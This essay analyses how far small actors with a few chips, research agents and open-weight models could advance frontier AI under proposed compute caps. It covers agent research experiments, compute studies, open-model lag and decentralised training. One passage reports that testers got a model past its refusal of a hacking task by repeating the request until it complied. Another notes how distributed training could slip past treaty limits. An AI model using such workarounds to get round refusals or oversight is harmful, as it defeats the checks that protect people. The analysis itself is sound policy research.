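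Other agents modify the software they run on. The Darwin Gödel Machine has coding agents rewrite their own code and keeps some of them based on their scores on two programming tests. AIDE², from the start-up Weco, changes the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop and keeps the versions that do better on separate tests. Weco called it "the first evidence of recursive self-improvement". That claim is true only in a limited sense, because the system improves the software around a language model and does not train a better model. A limit on training FLOP would therefore not cover it.

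Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar. After a pilot experiment went badly, they asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model than the one doing the research, to fix the agent's software. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to solve the underlying problems.

### Two unpublished research questions

The main experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is the best public test so far of whether an agent can do a whole research project alone. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors then graded what the agents wrote. One question asked whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and adjust each by changing the model's weights. The other asked for an alarm to warn users when a model for tabular data, such as clinical records, became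 less accurate on new data.

Each agent had its own computer, full internet access, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8 and a separate budget for chips. This is more than most hobbyists would spend, but a university group could afford it.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and used hundreds of hours of chip time without trouble. When the researchers' colleagues were asked beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

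The papers were bad, though. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the paper on data tables got a 1. The second agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Both agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The reviewers found the early hypotheses sensible and similar to their own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results disappointed. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in fourteen hours and never went back to look for a better one, although it had more than a hundred hours left. AI reviewers warned the agents about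 many of the same weaknesses that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

Neither agent spent even half of its budget for Claude, so more money would probably not have helped. They lacked the judgement to see that an approach was failing and to start again. People in a small research group can supply that judgement. The student reads her agent's log every morning, and if it had abandoned a good idea after one weak test, she could tell it to try again with better data. Agents that fail when they work alone for six days may still speed up her research a great deal, so a ban on any system able to "greatly accelerate" AI research could cover them.

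Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on data tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a dataset with a real shift in it, whereas the earlier one had mostly relied on artificial shifts. But it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best candidate, and made most of the same mistakes. So one model or one piece of software can't fully explain the poor results.

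The study has serious limits, which Kirgis and colleagues describe at length. They used only two papers and five runs, including the pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not stop and report failure. I doubt bias explains scores this low, but two papers cannot show how often agents would fail on other questions. Newer models may also do better.

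Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much progress in frontier AI depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from thousands of small improvements to well-defined scores, agents can already do much of the work that matters, and the failure of their papers is irrelevant. If progress depends mainly on new ideas, agents still cannot do the most important part of the work.

### Open software, closed models

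The agent in the main experiment ran on OpenClaw, which is free to download, but it used an Anthropic model, so Anthropic could have stopped the project by closing the account. *AutoScientists* depended on Anthropic in the same way. Autoresearch works with any coding agent, but Karpathy's instructions suggest Claude or Codex.

Providers may refuse to let their models help with AI research. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would quietly limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier models, then walked the policy back after researchers protested, according to Willison (2026). Kirgis and colleagues still cited Anthropic's limits as the reason they could not test Fable 5 as a researcher. But a refusal does not stop people from using what an agent has already found. Reproducing the *AutoScientists* result takes Karpathy's code and the improved training file, with no help from an AI model.

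An open framework is also not much use with a weak model. *AlphaLab* (2026) ran two closed OpenAI models in the same research software. GPT-5.2 improved a small language model over 50 experiments. The smaller GPT-5.1-mini used up its budget on 33 experiments without converting the score into the right units, and identified the mistake too late. If open-weight models made mistakes like this, a ban enforced through closed providers would stop most small actors.

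Several tests from 2026 compare open-weight and closed models in the same software, and they suggest that open-weight models are worse but usable. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well an agent can post-train a small language model, typically one with three or four billion parameters. The table compares the best open-weight result in OpenCode, an open framework, with that of a closed model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table also includes *NIBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks. These tasks are not AI research, but the test is useful because it ran each model twice, once with instructions on which method to use and once without.

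| Test | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| *PostTrainBench*, average score in % | 17.3 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 13.9 (GLM 5) |
| *NIBench*, method given, 0 to 1 | 0.935 to 0.994 | 0.497 to 0.845 |
| *NIBench*, method withheld, 0 to 1 | 0.810 to 0.949 | 0.125 to 0.658 |

Open-weight models lost 0.38 on average when they had to choose the method themselves, compared with 0.09 for closed models. This suggests that a small actor without access to closed models would struggle most with the open-ended part of research. However, the two best open-weight models in the test had only 122 billion and 27 billion parameters, and much larger ones exist, so some of the gap may come from size. The two smaller models are a realistic choice for the student, since at one byte per parameter even the larger one would fit on the two H100s she uses to run her agent.

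Better software can make up for some of the difference. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, introduces a framework built for the *PostTrainBench* tasks. On one of them, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 29.9 in Claude Code and 35.7 in the new framework. On another, its score rose from 25.0 to 33.1. The older GLM-4.7 had averaged only 7.5 in OpenCode, no better than leaving the raw models alone, but it scored about 31 on each of these two tasks in ANDES, another specialised framework. The averages cover different sets of tasks, and *TrainExplorer* evaluates its own framework, so the exact figures call for some caution. Still, a gap that large suggests that a model can become much more useful for research after its release, without any change to its weights. A ban on publishing new open-weight models would not prevent this, since people could keep writing better software for the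 models they had already downloaded.

Other comparisons change the model and the software together, so they are harder to interpret. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on seven machine-learning tasks, from classifying images to forecasting temperatures. The full set takes at most seven hours on one A100, an older data-centre chip, and each agent attempted it five times. The closed models did better than the two open-weight ones, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. But the Claude and GPT models ran in their own companies' software, while the Kimi models ran in OpenCode. *PostTrainBench* found that company software usually gets better results from the same model, so OpenCode may explain some of the Kimi models' disadvantage.

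Kampa and colleagues also ran the Kimi models through a commercial service rather than on their own chips. Small actors often do this because the largest open-weight models need more memory than their own hardware has. They still depend on a company, but if one host refuses them, they can use the same model through another. Researchers can also depend on a company for the software that runs the model. *NatureBench* (2026), a test based on papers in the Nature family of journals, used Anthropic's Claude Code to run models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies as well as Anthropic's own. If Anthropic withdrew Claude Code, a researcher using it with an open-weight model could keep the model but would have to switch to other software.

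No published experiment seems to have repeated the test by Kirgis and colleagues with an open-weight model. The evidence that small actors could manage without closed models comes almost entirely from tasks with a clear score.

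## How much computing power useful AI research has needed

Each of the student's five-minute experiments uses roughly a hundred-millionth of the computing in a 10^25 FLOP training run. If experiments that small can produce methods that improve frontier models, a ban that doesn't reach her leaves a real gap. The gap matters much less if useful research needs a large cluster. Two studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much computing useful research needs.

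### Barnett's count of past innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing was used to create methods that large developers later adopted. Barnett works at MIRI, and his main finding suits its case for restricting research. But he lists his figures for every method, so they are easy to check.

He started from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open-weight models when they came out, because their developers had described the training in detail. He went through the technical reports on these models and their predecessors and collected 36 algorithmic innovations, meaning changes in method that give more capability from the same computing power. He included a method if the developers had used it, regardless of how often other researchers cited it. All 36 concern pre-training, the long first stage in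 which a model learns to predict text.

For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model for the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. The table converts some of his figures into H100-equivalents and into time on the student's eight-chip server.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the original paper | H100-equivalents | Time on the student's server |
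|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 | 3.5 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 | 12 hours |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads the memory load of training over many chips | Negligible | 50 | Not enough chips |
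| FlashAttention (2022) | Runs one costly step with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against training data | 1.05 × 10^23 | Not listed | 1 year |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | Not listed | 4 years |

Half of the 36 innovations took no more than about 10^21 FLOP, which the student's server can deliver in under four days. Barnett also finds that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. Nine innovations used hardly any FLOP, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and a short test is enough, but several of those nine spread training over a large cluster, so their inventors needed one. Only about a dozen of the 36 meet both the FLOP limit and the hardware limit. If the student could spend a month on each, the number would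 rise to about 17, assuming that the experiments in papers with no hardware figure would fit on her server.

Academics developed seven of the innovations, five of which meet both limits. British academics invented RMSNorm using about a seventh of the capacity of one H100, and Meta later used the method in Llama.

Recent innovations look much less accessible. Among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, the computing used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. Barnett lists eight innovations from 2024, and seven of them would have kept the student's server busy for about eight months or more. If the trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers tend to use the chips they have, and a company with thousands of them has little reason to find out whether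 a smaller experiment would have been enough. The trend may therefore partly reflect how many chips were available.

Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. MIRI's treaty caps each training run, but Barnett considers stricter caps on an actor's total computing. Under a cap of 10^21 FLOP a month, for example, the student would have to switch off her server on the fourth day. Even so, a cap equal to the computing that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and researchers under a cap would probably learn to do more with less computing. He thinks governments would need to combine caps with other measures, such as laws.

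### Gains that depend on scale

A count like this treats every innovation as equally valuable. Analysts who estimate a method's value usually express it as a multiplier. If the method halves the FLOP needed to reach a given prediction error, the developer in effect has twice as many chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that this is oversimplified, partly because it assumes the multiplier is the same for small and large models.

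In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its parts one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern parts reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Because improvements can overlap, adding up the results of hundreds of nightly experiments can overstate the total gain.

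Even with generous allowances for methods they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 at this scale. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing used, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the error that no model could remove. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error falls as computing grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. That looks like a small difference, but it means that the Transformer's advantage almost doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. For a fairly easy error target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer. For a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves gives a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352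 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use to represent 2023. (The 352 is for an early version of the Transformer.)

The other innovation whose value grew is a rule for dividing computing between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on the model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase both equally. Gundlach and colleagues treat the Chinchilla result as correct and derive a formula for how much computing it saves. The newer rule saves about 1% at 10^19 FLOP and cuts the computing needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The student could compare the two rules at the smaller scale in under two hours, but she would conclude that the choice made no difference.

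Gains found at small scale can also fade as computing grows. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a paper on filtering low-quality text out of training data. Filtering helped at small scale, but its benefit shrank as computing grew, and with enough computing it was best not to filter at all. A nightly search on small models would keep a change like this because it helps at the scale being tested.

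On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together make up 88% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. The researchers conclude that better algorithms have helped companies with a lot of computing power far more than they have helped small developers.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the 2023 figures extend the curves to tens of thousands of times more computing than the experiments used. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the error measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their estimate of the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with 3,360 originally. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. But the two innovations still made up most of the gain in every version they tried. Gundlach and colleagues may also have understated how much depends on scale, because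 they gave mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, a fixed advantage of two, while two papers that Forethought cites found advantages of 7 and 20 that were still growing.

### Finding an idea and proving that it scales

Both studies can be right, because Barnett measured how much computing power it took to present an idea, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the idea helped at different scales. The Transformer's inventors needed less hardware than one H100 to present it, but they could not have measured a 352-fold advantage with that hardware. The Transformer became enormously valuable as other people built larger models. The Chinchilla researchers could not have shown their effect with so little computing power, because it barely shows up in small runs. This helps explain why their paper used 2,600 times as much computing power as the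 Transformer paper.

Barnett's figures also leave out most of the search, because he counts only the experiments in the published papers and not the ideas that failed before anyone wrote a paper. Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments to find some 20 improvements, or 35 for each success. If that ratio held for the Transformer, and failures used as much computing as successes, the whole search would have taken 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or five days on the student's server. The search for an innovation whose paper used 10^21 FLOP would have taken four months on the same server. Real failures often use less computing, because people stop them early. Still, the experiments at a frontier company use a great deal of computing in total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing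 for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs.

Then someone has to show that the idea works in a large model, and Barnett notes that only some of his papers did so. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, relays reports from industry that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. An untested idea from a small group is therefore worth much less than a proven one, though a large company can test it with little of its computing power. Two runs of 10^22 FLOP, one with the new method and one without, would take the student 72 days and a company with 10,000 H100s an hour and a half.

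Forethought argues that if most past improvement depended on growing computing budgets, progress under a fixed limit on training would be slower than the treaty's drafters assume, which would weaken the case for MIRI's research limits. But if companies keep building larger clusters, a research ban would be less effective, because the best ideas would become easy to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would notice.

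### Whether extra labour can replace chips

AI agents could give the student a lot of cheap research labour, but not more chips for experiments. How much the extra labour helps depends on whether clever planning can replace experiments. Economists have tried to measure this for large companies, mainly to predict whether automated research would lead to runaway progress.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. This is the percentage change in the ratio of computing to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. Companies can readily replace one with the other if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1 they need both, and adding researchers without adding chips soon stops helping.

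One version of the model gives an elasticity of substitution between computing and labour of 2.58, and another gives −0.10. The first version counts raw computing power. Computing became much cheaper compared with wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if one could easily replace the other. The second version counts how many experiments close to the size of a frontier model a company can run. These became more expensive as models grew, and the companies kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers could not do without them. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace frontier-scale experiments at all.

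With only 27 observations, it is hard to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. In the later estimate for OpenAI, experiments used nine times as much computing as the final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out in their calculation, but they acknowledge that if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be "badly wrong".

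Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of computing would slow automated research only at a late stage. His argument uses ρ, which equals 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. When ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can speed up research on a fixed number of chips only up to a ceiling. If labour and computing have equal weight, that ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). An estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing implies that research could go at most about six times faster. Davidson thinks −0.2 to 0 is more likely for AI, and −0.2 would put the ceiling at 32 times.

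He argues that AI research should be more flexible than a factory because researchers can design better experiments, stop bad ones early and extrapolate from small models. More efficient algorithms also let them run more experiments on the same chips. He responds to the objection that only near-frontier experiments count by arguing that progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips and the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments.

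That reply is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right. Algorithmic progress may have looked steady because growing training runs kept making a few old ideas more valuable, while new ones became harder to find. Davidson's range for ρ also depends heavily on his own judgement, informed by talking to AI researchers, that a low ceiling is implausible. He calls the post a rough research note. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing within a year.

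Newer work has not settled the question. Ho and Whitfill calculate, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that allowing for limited computing cuts the estimated returns to research to about a third, too low for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They want companies to assign computing budgets to researchers at random and measure the effect on their output. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. They estimate that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. They put the actual gain since coding agents appeared at roughly 9% per point, and they think it is rising. That estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and no company has published how much computing its research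 agents use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model from October 2026, covers only labour and leaves the limits on experiments to future research.

These estimates come from companies with thousands of chips, so they apply only loosely to one server. If Davidson is right, better agents could help the student get far more out of the six chips she uses for experiments. If the frontier-experiment estimate is right, the agents would help her mainly with ideas she can test on small models. Running more agents on her own server would also leave her fewer chips for experiments.

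### What eight chips are enough for

The student could find any idea that shows its value in a small run. That would include a discovery as big as the Transformer, because her five-minute runs fall within the range where Gundlach and colleagues measured its advantage. Nobody knows whether another idea like that remains to be found. She would probably miss another scaling rule like Chinchilla's, and she might keep a method whose benefit shrinks in larger runs, such as data filtering. She could not properly test a new way to train across a thousand chips.

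Her prospects may be better outside pre-training, which is all Barnett counted. Improvements to agent software can need no training at all, and experiments on post-training have usually needed less computing power. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, also depends on scale, because a small model may rarely succeed and so have little to learn from, but it says the evidence is inconclusive.

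She could also produce decent evidence that an idea scales. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, which are much slower than her H100s. She could likewise train a series of small models with and without her change and check whether the gap widens as the models get larger. That might persuade a company to try the method, although the wide range in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolations shows that she could say little about its value in a frontier model.

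A researcher with eight chips could not train a frontier model herself. DeepSeek-V3 was famous for its efficiency, but its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That would take 40 years on eight H800s. Better methods clearly matter, since the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s and was no better. But the most effective methods DeepSeek used work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

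A more efficient training method would not necessarily help her catch up either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a tenfold gap in computing stays tenfold if everyone benefits equally from the same improvement. Suppose she published a way to train models with a tenth of the computing. Even with that method, she would need four years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, while a company that read her paper could use the computing it saved to train a much larger model.

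## How quickly open models and cheap computing catch up

The student's server would need decades to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, but she can download the finished model for free. If open-weight models keep following closed ones, she soon won't need a closed model for most of what research agents do today. The open-weight lag is how long a capability takes to reach an open-weight model after it appears in the best closed one. Measurements from 2026 range from about two to seven months, depending on the tasks and on what counts as catching up.

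### Measuring the lag

Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model then available and finding the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

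The four-month figure depends on a generous test. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. That two-month difference is larger than the increase from three months to four, which is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

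Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Companies that build closed models also don't release some of their strongest ones, so the index leaves those out.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows like this between any two releases, it looks shorter when measured on release day than as a daily average like Epoch AI's. Two other well-known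 releases since 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, had lags of 71 and 130 days.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December and matched the general score of Claude Fable 5, released 175 days earlier. Kirgis and colleagues could not test how well Fable 5 does research because of Anthropic's limits on AI research. Anyone can download Ergo, and no company can refuse users' requests. But equal general scores do not prove that Ergo is as good at research.

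### Hacking tasks and research tasks

Open models can lag further behind closed ones on single skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first figures on hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, each with five attempts, the open model GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older.

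AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. But the long network task is more like a research project than the short tasks are, and the lag was longer on it. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. If they lost track of the plan, they would probably have the same trouble with research.

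In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking seemed to be closing. It cautioned that open-weight models might not soon match two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps. Open-weight models still had not matched them by late July, when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6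 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index.

| Measured by | Tasks | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka | Many benchmarks combined | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
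| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The evidence on AI research is thinner. GLM 5 came out eleven weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 but scored lower on *PostTrainBench*, so the lag on that test was longer than eleven weeks, though the scores do not show by how much. In an older comparison, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning coding tasks. DeepSeek-R1 arrived only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model but did not fully close the gap.

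Whether open-weight models are good enough for the student's work matters more to her than how far behind they are. Karpathy's agent found its 20 or so improvements in early 2026. Even with a seven-month lag, a comparable open-weight model would have been available online by the autumn.

### Who releases the models and what they run on

Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. None of these is a small actor. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train V4-Pro and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. The student's server would take 96 years to train V4-Pro. The MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden both runs. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts at 10^25, so it would not have covered either run even if American law applied in China.

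Running the largest models is also beyond most small actors. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If the student compressed each parameter to half a byte, which usually reduces accuracy slightly, the weights would still fill 1.4 terabytes. She would need 18 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, to hold them. She has eight, and the MIRI agreement allows only 16 outside a monitored facility. Amazon Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, would fit on seven if compressed the same way, leaving her one chip for experiments. A user willing to accept much slower answers could instead keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory. The agreement's chip limit would not prevent this, because it is based on computing capacity rather than memory.

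Models that fit on one chip are much weaker. On another Artificial Analysis index, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, while two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, score 20 each. With 27 billion parameters, the Qwen model would fit on a single H100 or, compressed, on a good gaming card. The published lags are for the best open-weight models, so they understate the lag for a hobbyist who runs everything at home.

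The alternative, renting the larger models from a host, can be very cheap. AISI's network attack used up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. If the price ratio between Claude and V4-Pro were the same for research, the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent to spend on Claude would shrink to $42 with V4-Pro.

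### Why a release is permanent

A developer permanently loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as AISI points out. It can delete its own download page but not the copies on other websites and private disks. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a two-terabyte drive when compressed.

Users can often train away a downloaded model's refusals, but AISI did not need to with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model refused a hacking task, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

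A ban that took effect on 3 December 2026 could have stopped Moonshot from publishing a better model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already published, would have stayed in circulation permanently. Laws against releasing weights have the same limit, since they only work before publication. But many small actors can use the largest models only through a commercial host, and a government can order hosts to stop offering them. Those actors would then be left with whatever models fit on their own machines.

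### Training over the internet

Small actors could also try to train a large model by pooling their computers. The main obstacle is slow communication between them. In ordinary training, each machine works on part of a batch of text, and then they all combine their proposed changes to the parameters before starting the next batch. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full set of changes is about 144 gigabytes. Sending it at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second would take more than five hours, and training needs many thousands of batches. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over the internet this way would take 5,000 years.

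Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, was the largest decentralised pre-training run completed by then. Each participant trained a separate copy of the model for a while, then sent a heavily compressed summary of how its parameters had changed. Software scored the summaries and chose which ones to merge, so strangers could take part without trusting each other. A blockchain network called Bittensor paid participants for useful contributions. *ImportAI 449* describes about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, the successor to the H100. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) counts more than 70, possibly because people came and went.

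Covenant-72B's training run used about 1.1 trillion tokens. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly five years on the student's server. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run up to 2025. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative. That is about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Companies rarely publish such figures, and there may have been larger runs since. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 20 times as much as Covenant-72B.

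Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, close to the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Meta released that model for anyone to download in July 2023, so the decentralised project was more than two and a half years behind, though it used only about 60% as much computing as Meta had.

TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B*, an enthusiastic account from an outlet that covers Bittensor, gives the only available figure for lost efficiency, a network overhead of about 6%. That probably means time spent on communication. The full loss is likely to be higher, because the copies of the model also drift apart between exchanges and may learn less from each token, and the software discards some contributions.

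These participants had more computing power than hobbyists usually do. Eight B200s match about 18 H100s in computing capacity, slightly over the MIRI agreement's limit for an unmonitored site. Each participant could have got under the limit by unplugging one chip. The whole run would still have needed approval because it exceeded 10^22 FLOP, but to enforce this, inspectors would have had to notice that 20 small sites were training one model.

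BlockEden.xyz reported in April that the network was planning a trillion-parameter model. But decentralised training doesn't necessarily favour small actors, because large companies can use similar methods to link their data centres. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt network that could do a training run 100 times larger than Grok 4's in about 100 days.

### The falling threshold

Small actors would not need to pool their computers if training became efficient enough. Suppose a model with a certain capability takes C(0) FLOP to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is

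C(t) = C(0) / g^t

The compute needed therefore falls to a lower level C* in log(C(0)/C*) / log g years. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and leave runs below 10^22 unmonitored, thresholds that are a factor of 100 apart. If g is 3, the compute needed falls by that factor in log 100 / log 3, or 4.2 years. A model that now takes a run at the ban threshold could then be trained without anyone's approval, and the student could train it in 36 days.

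| g | Basis | Time from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | The most that Gundlach and colleagues could explain at small scale, 2012 to 2023 | 11 years |
| 2.5 | The earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over the same period | 5 years |
| 3 | The rate that Scher and colleagues cite | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Assumed, for comparison | 2.6 years |
| 16 | Assumed, for comparison | 1.7 years |
| 60 | Assumed, for comparison | 1.1 years |

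The wait depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, g, so even large errors in g matter less than one might expect. Raising g from 3 to 60, a 20-fold increase, shortens the wait by a factor of less than four.

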